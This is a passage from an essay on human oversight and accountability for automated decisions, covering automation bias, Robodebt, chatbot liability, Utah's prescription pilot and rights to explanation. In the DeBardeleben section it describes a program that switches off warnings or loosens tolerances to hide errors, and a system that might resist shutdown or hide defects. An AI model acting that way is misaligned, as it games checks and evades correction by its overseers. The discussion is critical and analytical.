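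The gain over the assistant alone is small and may be due to chance. Still, the students had much of what the official in the benefits office needs: 80 minutes of training, a checklist, up to ten minutes a case, and advice they could verify by reading one highlighted line. A reviewer can't verify a judgment that someone is dangerous or a poor credit risk by reading one line.

### Whether answering for the result makes reviewers careful

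Making reviewers answerable might give them a reason to check. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that feeling accountable for one's own decisions can reduce automation bias. In an experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), paying people for deciding independently reduced their overreliance and improved the results.

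Incentives for reviewers to check carefully cost more as programs improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports this finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, and simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Suppose that checking a case takes €1 worth of a reviewer's effort and always reveals an error if there is one. If the program is wrong in one case in ten, a bonus of just over €10 for each error caught makes checking worth her while. If it is wrong in one case in a thousand, the bonus must exceed €1,000.

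Being answerable for decisions can also lead reviewers to rely on tools they doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice will be asked to explain any later crime, but she won't have to answer for imprisoning someone needlessly, because nobody discovers that mistake.

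Reviewers may also lack the skill they need, because people acquire it by doing the work that the program has taken over. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on its human operator, who had little control over what happened. She compares the operator, who protects the system and its makers from blame, to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside.

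One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, though a better-designed panel might have prevented them.

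In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to federal investigators, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, had reduced the crew from two people to one, and did little to check that drivers were watching the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

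Vasquez could have braked if she had been watching, so she was more than a scapegoat. But the company had her watch for a rare failure for hours with nothing else to do, a task that people are known to do badly. One flawed assumption behind human oversight, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), is that systems will hand control to a person when they meet an unusual case. Punishing the driver gives other drivers a reason to pay attention, but it doesn't give the company a reason to put back the second crew member, so the public learns little from the conviction about whether the next test car is safe.

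### When the law counts a person as involved

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a company might hope to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" without reviewing the decision. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines meant to prevent this. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

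The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the staff knew or were qualified to do.

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 closed another loophole in Article 22, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. The scoring itself counts as the decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on the score, so a bank employee's later signature does not exempt the case from Article 22.

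The court did not define "strongly". Suppose a bank's staff depart from the score in 3% of cases. They may be accepting the score without reading the files, or they may be examining every file and finding that the score is nearly always right. A regulator could not tell which from the rate of agreement alone, but could find out by slipping files with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags.

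The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law in February 2026, loosened the restriction and put the test into statute. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Companies may make most such decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could strengthen or weaken the protection without a new Act.

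The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions under which people review automated decisions. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

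Article 14 also names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the maker of a system must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, and they question how the Act divides responsibility between the maker and the organisation that employs the overseers. A maker can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how many cases an employer gives each reviewer. The doctors in Pakistan had been taught to be wary of a chatbot's errors, but the errors still lowered their scores. Flagging doubtful cases may help more than a general warning. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with a chatbot whose advice was again wrong in half the cases. Those who also saw its benchmark accuracy, and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of each recommendation, scored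 7.6 percentage points higher.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is often described as a case of a government replacing people with a computer. People claiming unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earned, the less benefit they received for that fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax office records, which showed only yearly totals. Where the two disagreed, the department often divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

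Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing, and correctly receives A$500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. Based on that average, she was entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$300 a fortnight while she was out of work. The calculation therefore shows a false overpayment of A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total.

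Before the scheme, an officer who found such a mismatch normally investigated it, and could require employers to produce pay records. From 2016 the department sent letters directing people to a website where they could confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the system used the average. The claimant now had to disprove the debt. Without the investigations, the department could start about as many cases in a week as it had previously handled in a year.

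The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people without a legal basis, and collected roughly A$751 million. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, and promised refunds in 2020. A class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes had heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves while facing debts. She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with social security law, but that the Cabinet was told no new legislation was needed. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the time and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled,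 which he denies.

Consequences for individuals came slowly. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission announced that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times in all. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after an inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

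### When the rule itself is unlawful

Restoring the old investigations would have prevented most of the false debts. An officer who obtained the woman's payslips would have seen that she earned nothing while she was on benefits. However, the officer would have helped her only by collecting that evidence. If the department had merely required somebody to approve each calculation, a conscientious reviewer would have divided A$13,000 by 26, found that the computer's arithmetic was correct, and signed. In the scheme's first year, before the website opened, staff processed the cases by hand and also used averages.

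The fault did not depend on computers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2023 that officials had for many years used a different unlawful method, called income apportionment. They spread the earnings on a payslip across benefit fortnights without knowing when the person had earned them. The practice continued until December 2020, and people were involved throughout.

Some staff recognized the problems with Robodebt. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 about the errors she was finding, but the scheme continued. She had the information and the competence, but she had authority over at most the file she was handling. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, had more authority. In several cases that year, he ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The department accepted his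 rulings for those claimants and did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a level of the tribunal that published its decisions. Without one, other claimants never heard of his rulings, and the department kept averaging income.

Correcting a single case could even keep the rule from being tested in court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The department also recalculated Amato's debt, but her lawyers were able to continue her case, partly because the government had taken her tax refund and owed her interest on it. A reviewer with the power to cancel only individual debts would have cleared the debts of people who complained, while hundreds of thousands of people who had not complained would still have been paying.

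Green's alternative to human oversight suits this problem better. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one, prove that any proposed human checks work, and submit that case to public review. The department would have had to disclose that it meant to infer fortnightly earnings from yearly totals, and any welfare lawyer could have replied that the law did not allow it. Yet the department's ministers and officials already had to justify the scheme to the Cabinet, and the Cabinet did not learn of the 2014 advice. A public review would have exposed the flaw only if the department had described its method accurately or the reviewers could have demanded the documents.

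## Who answers when no person decided

The Royal Commission could trace Robodebt's false debts to officials who went ahead despite legal advice against the method. But software that learns from data may cause harm that nobody chose or could have predicted. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems unfair to blame anyone.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that sets patients' doses of a blood thinner and keeps revising its own rules as results come in. It does well for two years. Then it gives far too much to a woman with an unusual combination of illnesses, and she bleeds to death. The argument that nobody is to blame has three premises:

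1. People are fairly to blame for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a learning system will do in a particular case.
3. The system is not something anyone can fairly blame.
4. Therefore nobody is fairly to blame when such a system causes harm.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes attack the wrong targets, the officer who sent it did not choose this target, and punishing the aircraft is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.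 He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too young to bear the responsibility.

### Denying, filling or welcoming the gap

The usual reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. We blame an owner who lets a dog that bites run loose in a playground, even though she could not have known which child it would bite. The hospital knew that its program would change and would sometimes be wrong. It could have set a maximum dose or stopped the program from learning after testing, and if it did neither, it is to blame for that failure.

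If the hospital took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same is true when a well-tested drug kills a patient with an unknown allergy. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a similar reply to Sparrow in 2016. They argued that the important question about autonomous weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design them. This seems right for most systems now in use, whose makers can test them and limit what they do. Some deaths will still be nobody's fault, as was already the case in medicine before it used software.

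In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed filling the gap by having someone of high rank agree in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does. She would accept this as a condition of holding the office, even if she had no other connection with the act. Similarly, ministers sometimes resign over failures they knew nothing about. But a promise can't make an innocent person deserve blame, just as volunteering to serve a murderer's sentence wouldn't make someone deserve it. She can still promise to explain, to pay or to resign, and would then have a good reason to ask, before signing, how well the robot had been tested.

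John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. In a 2022 paper he discusses tragic choices, in which a person must sacrifice something important whatever she does. If two patients need the only ventilator, the doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years. Danaher thinks this burden is a real harm, and that letting machines make some of these choices could spare people from it.

The relief may be smaller than it looks, because somebody still has to decide whether the program should favour the patient more likely to survive or the one with more years to live. That person makes the tragic choice for every future pair of patients. The doctor no longer has to choose, but the dead patient's family may have lost the person they would have questioned.

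### Blame, liability and explanation

Most of this dispute is about blame. Liability, a legal duty to compensate, has different conditions, and so does a duty to explain.

| | What it requires | Who could bear it for the blood-thinner death |
|---|---|---|
| **Blame** | Someone did wrong and could have acted otherwise | Perhaps nobody |
| **Liability** | A law or contract that makes someone pay, with or without fault | The hospital, the program's maker or an insurer |
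| **Duty to explain** | Records of what happened, and a forum entitled to ask for them | The hospital and the maker, if they kept records |

The law has long made people pay for harm that was not their fault. Employers in many countries must pay for damage their staff carelessly cause at work, even if they chose and supervised those staff well. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states had until December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. If the maker doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes a defect. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so the dead woman's family could use it, but OQ, who lost only a loan, could not.

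A firm may be able to pay compensation for a harmful automated decision without being able to explain what went wrong. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes automated decisions as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software services and business rules, often controlled by different companies. The firm that uses the system may log its inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model ran or what thresholds applied. If the hospital's records are like that, the family can receive compensation, but the next patient will not learn whether the fault remains.

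Makers can also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes engineers as people who "stand behind" their products. Drivers who rely on a bridge also indirectly trust its engineers, whom they will never meet. In 1907, a half-built bridge near Quebec collapsed and killed dozens of workers. People largely held one consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, responsible because he had stretched a known design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing. After more recent failures, such as Volkswagen's emissions software, people have distrusted companies and regulators too.

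Nickel makes two objections to explaining trust in automation this way. When a surgeon works with a robot, she relies on what the robot does during the operation, and its engineers contribute nothing at that moment. Engineers also design banisters and buses, so the account cannot explain why trusting automation would differ from relying on any other object. Both objections concern whether the machine itself is trusted, so the maker's commitment can still be a reason for confidence. Nickel accepts that a designer's commitment to the user's interests can help support her expectation that the system will do its job. His second condition for warranted trust is that she would find the system's reasons relevant and strong enough if she knew them.

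The commitment gives more or less reason for confidence depending on what the maker must do when the product fails. That obligation varies widely, as the examples of an airline, a device maker and a prescription company show.

### A chatbot's false advice

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, was looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. A chatbot there replied that customers could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

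Moffatt complained to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected the idea. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not explain why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

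The tribunal could compare the chatbot's advice, which Moffatt had saved in a screenshot, with Air Canada's own policy. It did not have to find a careless employee or learn how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada had not explained. A refused borrower has no such record or policy to point to. The decision gives future customers only modest reassurance, because few people will sue over a few hundred dollars, and an airline might find it cheaper to pay those who do than to correct its chatbot.

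### A maker that accepts liability

A company can also volunteer to answer for its product. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. Among the 819 patients in the main trial whose results could be analysed, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

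The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the program's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that this is fairer than leaving liability with a family doctor who cannot read retinal images. The doctor is still responsible for using the device on the wrong patients and for what she does with the result.

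The program misses about 13% of patients with the disease, and the company can treat those misses as a cost. If 10% of patients have the disease, the program misses it in 1.3% of everyone tested. If one miss in a hundred leads to a successful claim of $200,000, claims cost the company an average of $26 a test. Halving the misses would save it $13 a test, so it has a reason to improve the program even if nobody is to blame for the errors.

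The promise is also evidence about the program, because a company that knew its product was much worse than the published figures would be unwise to make such a promise. This reasoning depends on patients discovering the misses, which may take years when a program has told them their eyes are healthy. The program also has one task and a measured error rate, so an insurer can price its mistakes much more easily than those of a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

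### Utah's prescription trial

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot made by the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. They include antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for twelve months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The trial has three phases:

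- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In the last phase, most patients would therefore receive a drug without a doctor having seen the decision. The state's licensing division has agreed not to act against the company for letting its program authorise renewals, and it will not discipline a doctor who was only the named prescriber. This keeps the doctor out of the moral crumple zone, but it also means that the doctor's licence is no longer at risk, as it normally would be.

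Harmed patients keep all their legal remedies against Doctronic, which must also cover any claims against the two state offices involved. Under state law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, Utah is not responsible for such claims. The state can cancel the agreement at any time. Doctronic answers to patients through the courts and to officials through monthly reports.

Patients' legal position was unclear from the start. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The company was asking patients to give up claims that its agreement with the state had left intact. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability". Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for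 its AI. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said the courts had not yet settled whether the company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. A harmed patient could therefore sue the company but would not know what she had to prove.

In April, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need changing or the patient may have developed side effects (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The head of the board said he had learned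 of the program from the news. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program in July was a doctor, and that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure is generous because the second doctor saw only renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate.

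The doctors also thought the program was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Doctronic can adjust it to approve more, which would help some patients and probably lead to more wrong renewals.

These reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to misuse the system. By the 3/*n* rule, even 250 patients without a serious incident would be compatible with an incident rate as high as 1.2%. Because a doctor checked each renewal first, the record is also weak evidence of how safe the program would be alone.

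Seven months in, the trial was still in its first phase. Doctronic expects to move on to fully automated renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires a review of every one. In October Utah added three more pilots, covering refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These too could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Doctors' reviews have supplied most of the evidence so far, so the evaluators will matter more as those reviews become rarer.

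### Consequences that fall on someone else

If Doctronic's program renews the wrong drug, the company may lose money and its permission to operate, but the program loses nothing. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. A human operator who misuses authority can suffer the consequences, but when software misuses authority, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

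DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his main example is a program that tries to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a warning, either of which might hide a real error. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that colleagues may find out and that her career may suffer. The program may predict that the change will hide an error and make it anyway, because predicting a consequence is different from having a stake in it. Alignment, which means training a system to behave as people intend, can make the shortcut less likely, but it doesn't give the program a stake in the result.

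DeBardeleben considers the objection that firm liability may be enough. On this view, we hold an autopilot's makers and operators to account rather than the autopilot, and they take care that it works. He accepts much of this and has no wish to shift blame from the firm to the software. But he argues that liability settles who pays after a failure, and something else has to stop the program from switching off the warning. The firm's responsibility must therefore take effect before the program acts. He recommends narrow permissions, a test area separate from the real system, records that nobody can alter, and a rule that whatever proposes an action must not be the only thing that approves and audits it. A second model is a weak check if it misses the same errors as the first.

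The reply is sound, but it concedes most of the objection. A laboratory that expects to pay for damage has a reason to install these controls, and if it does, holding the firm liable has worked. Still, a scientist's concern for her career can restrain her in situations no manager anticipated, while a control blocks only the kinds of action somebody thought to block. That is a good reason to give a program less freedom than an equally skilled employee. But the scientist's career also gives her a reason to hide her mistakes, as Post Office managers had a reason to hide Horizon's.

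### Whether a machine could answer for itself

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that software can be a moral agent without having a mind. They count a system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, can change the rules by which it does so, and can cause moral good or evil. A rescue dog that finds a buried child does good, and we praise it, even though the search may be a game to the dog.

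Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. A program can be accountable for a harm because it was the source, but being responsible would require intentions and understanding. People could then censure the program by modifying it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it. This lets investigators describe a harm that no person intended. But "accountable" means much less here than it does for Bovens, for whom an accountable actor has to justify its conduct to a forum and may face consequences. Deleting a faulty program protects the next patient, as scrapping a faulty pump does, but it doesn't make anyone justify the harm.

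For a sanction to deter a program, several things would have to be true:

- The program would need lasting preferences about its own future, so that it had something to lose.
- The program that bore the sanction would have to be the one that acted, or one whose fate mattered to it. This is hard to arrange when a company runs thousands of copies and replaces them every few months.
- It would have to expect that misconduct would probably lead to the sanction.
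- Somebody would have to be able to impose the sanction even if the program tried to prevent it.

DeBardeleben thinks most current systems fail the first requirement on this list. A language model often retains nothing from one request to the next unless engineers store it, and that record is part of the surrounding software rather than the model. Developers penalise models during training, but this changes their behaviour by altering the models themselves. A speed camera, by contrast, gives a driver a new reason to slow down without changing the driver's character.

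He also doubts that developers should try to meet these conditions. A system that wanted to keep running might resist being shut down, or hide its defects to keep its authority. Officials hide mistakes too, but they can't copy themselves elsewhere. Trying to make a program answerable could therefore make it harder to correct, whereas people can now correct most programs, which have no reason to resist. The ability to correct a system is a better reason to rely on it than a threat it might learn to evade.

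Legal personhood is a separate proposal because it does not require feelings. A company, for example, is a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission did not take up the idea.

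An electronic person could pay only from money somebody had given it. Suppose a company puts €1 million into a fund for its robot, and the robot does €5 million of damage. If the robot alone is liable, the victims lose €4 million they could have claimed from the company. Compulsory insurance would cover them, but the company could buy that even if the robot were not a legal person. The proposal would be more useful where victims cannot find an owner, as with the unchangeable pools of Tornado Cash, but then there may be nobody to put money in the fund.

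Personhood could also let a company shift responsibility onto its own software. Air Canada's defence came close to treating its website chatbot as a separate person, and it failed partly because no law recognised the chatbot as one. If the law had, Moffatt might have won C$650.88 against the chatbot, which had no assets to pay it.

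## What is owed to the person decided about

Air Canada could put things right with Jake Moffatt by paying him, because he had lost only money. A prisoner denied parole may think somebody owes him more than money, however good the decision was.

Suppose a country lets a program decide parole. Independent testers have followed thousands of cases and found that, for every ethnic group, it keeps fewer harmless people in prison and releases fewer dangerous ones than the best human panel. If its results get worse, the prison service must answer to a court. The program denies parole to Daniel, who is twelve years into a life sentence. The decision is correct, because he would have attacked someone, but nobody has read his file.

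Daniel can't complain that the program is unreliable or biased, but many people will still feel that he has a complaint. That feeling alone is weak evidence, because it is hard to imagine an excellent program without thinking of the faults of real ones. The moral claim that he has a complaint needs reasons that would apply even if the program were as good as described.

### Somebody to own the decision

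In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that a program's decision can wrong a person even if human experts would have reached the same one. Applied to Daniel, her argument is roughly this:

1. Those who decide whether a man goes free owe him respect as a person.
2. To show that respect, somebody must grasp what the decision means for his life and endorse it as their own.
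3. A program can do neither.
4. Therefore, if only a program decides, he does not get the respect he deserves, even if the decision is correct.

The second premise describes what Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. She is thinking mainly of judges and doctors, who already have duties to particular defendants and patients.

She takes her notion of respect from a 1977 article by the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two attitudes called respect. *Appraisal respect* is a good opinion of someone's character or skill, which people can earn or lose. *Recognition respect* means giving proper weight to what someone is, when deciding how to act. A judge may find a murderer contemptible and still owe him recognition respect because he is a person.

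Susienka defends the third premise by arguing that AI has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability, so it cannot appreciate what another ten years in prison would be like. The second premise is harder to defend. Legislators could give weight to every prisoner's humanity at once, for example by telling the program's designers to treat a year of needless imprisonment as a very grave harm. Susienka therefore needs to explain why somebody must weigh Daniel's humanity again when deciding his case. She says that a person deserves a judgment about his own case, "not a report about people like me", but a human panel also judges Daniel partly by what similar prisoners have done. Her better reason is that someone should have to face what the state is doing to him, because otherwise officials come to treat a grave act as routine.

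She also thinks handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. Judges who must apply a law to the person in front of them have to keep asking whether the law is right. A program could impose an unjust mandatory sentence ten thousand times without anyone hesitating. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it concerns the quality of the law over many years and does not show that anyone has wronged Daniel.

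### Reasons a person can use

Daniel may also want to know why the program refused him. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. Its real example is a group of teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a complex, proprietary model rated them poorly. They could find nobody to explain the ratings.

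Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who live under rules need to be able to influence them, plan around them and contest mistakes. This need is strongest in institutions that hold power over people and that they can't avoid, and prison is an extreme case. Daniel might learn from an explanation that the program gives great weight to recent violence, why it does so, and what generally makes prisoners less dangerous. He could then take a course, or point out that the fight in his file involved another man, not him. Vredenburgh does not ask for an account of every step in the calculation, which would be expensive and of little use to him.

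Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of unfairness would be enough. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh notes that most applicants with the same evidence would not have known how to interpret it without the employer's reasons for using the test.

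In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. One reason to doubt such a right is that a person may need a remedy more than an explanation. Robodebt's victims needed the government to cancel their debts, whether or not they understood the income averaging behind them. But few could show that a debt was false without knowing how the department had calculated it. The case for explanation is therefore weaker where another body reliably finds such errors on people's behalf, but few institutions have one.

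EU law now protects part of what Vredenburgh describes. In the Austrian case about the €10 telephone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer needed an explanation so that she could give her side and contest the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her, in terms she could understand, which of her data it had used and how. A detailed description of every step would not be enough, and the company could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. That would help her only if the company reran its actual model, since approximations like LIME's can mislead people about how much they need to change.

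The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

Explaining a decision afterwards may not put right a wrong done in making it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people proper *consideration*, which concerns both the evidence they use and how they act on it. A parole board that refuses to open a psychologist's letter seems to wrong the prisoner even if the letter would have changed nothing, and explaining the refusal later doesn't undo that wrong. A program could read the letter, so this argument counts against systems that leave out relevant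 evidence or use evidence they shouldn't. Grant and colleagues claim only that automated decisions *sometimes* violate these duties.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public at large must be able to know how the powerful govern, and to challenge them if need be. Opaque systems may make that impossible. On this view, explaining the decision to Daniel privately would not be enough, because the state imprisons him in its citizens' name and they also need to judge how it uses its power.

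None of these three arguments requires a human to decide. Vredenburgh applies hers to human bureaucracies too, which can be as baffling as any program. If Daniel's program considers all the evidence and the prison service explains and publishes its rules, he still has a complaint only under Susienka's argument.

### When people decide worse

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examines the case for such a right and rejects it. Susienka mistakenly lists him as a supporter. Huq doubts that people show more respect than machines. An official in a busy court or welfare office may judge someone in minutes, and may dislike them for a bad reason. The person being judged must also expose their failings to a powerful stranger, and some people would find a machine less humiliating.

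Huq also argues that adding human judgment often makes decisions worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules, advisory rather than binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In several studies of probation, officers who overrode a risk score made the forecasts less accurate.

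*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) replies that this general line of argument oversimplifies both kinds of decision-making, and that judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations. That may be true of real programs, but the parole program makes fewer mistakes by stipulation. Suppose human panels wrongly refuse parole to 10% of harmless prisoners and the program wrongly refuses it to 5%. Of 1,000 harmless prisoners, the panels would keep 100 in prison and the program 50. A right to a human decision would then keep 50 more of them in prison. It would be hard to justify this to those 50 by saying that a human decision showed them more respect.

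Huq's alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which rests on sound data and meets professional standards. Officials would test and repair the whole system instead of rehearing individual cases. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic response in *The Regulatory Review*, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

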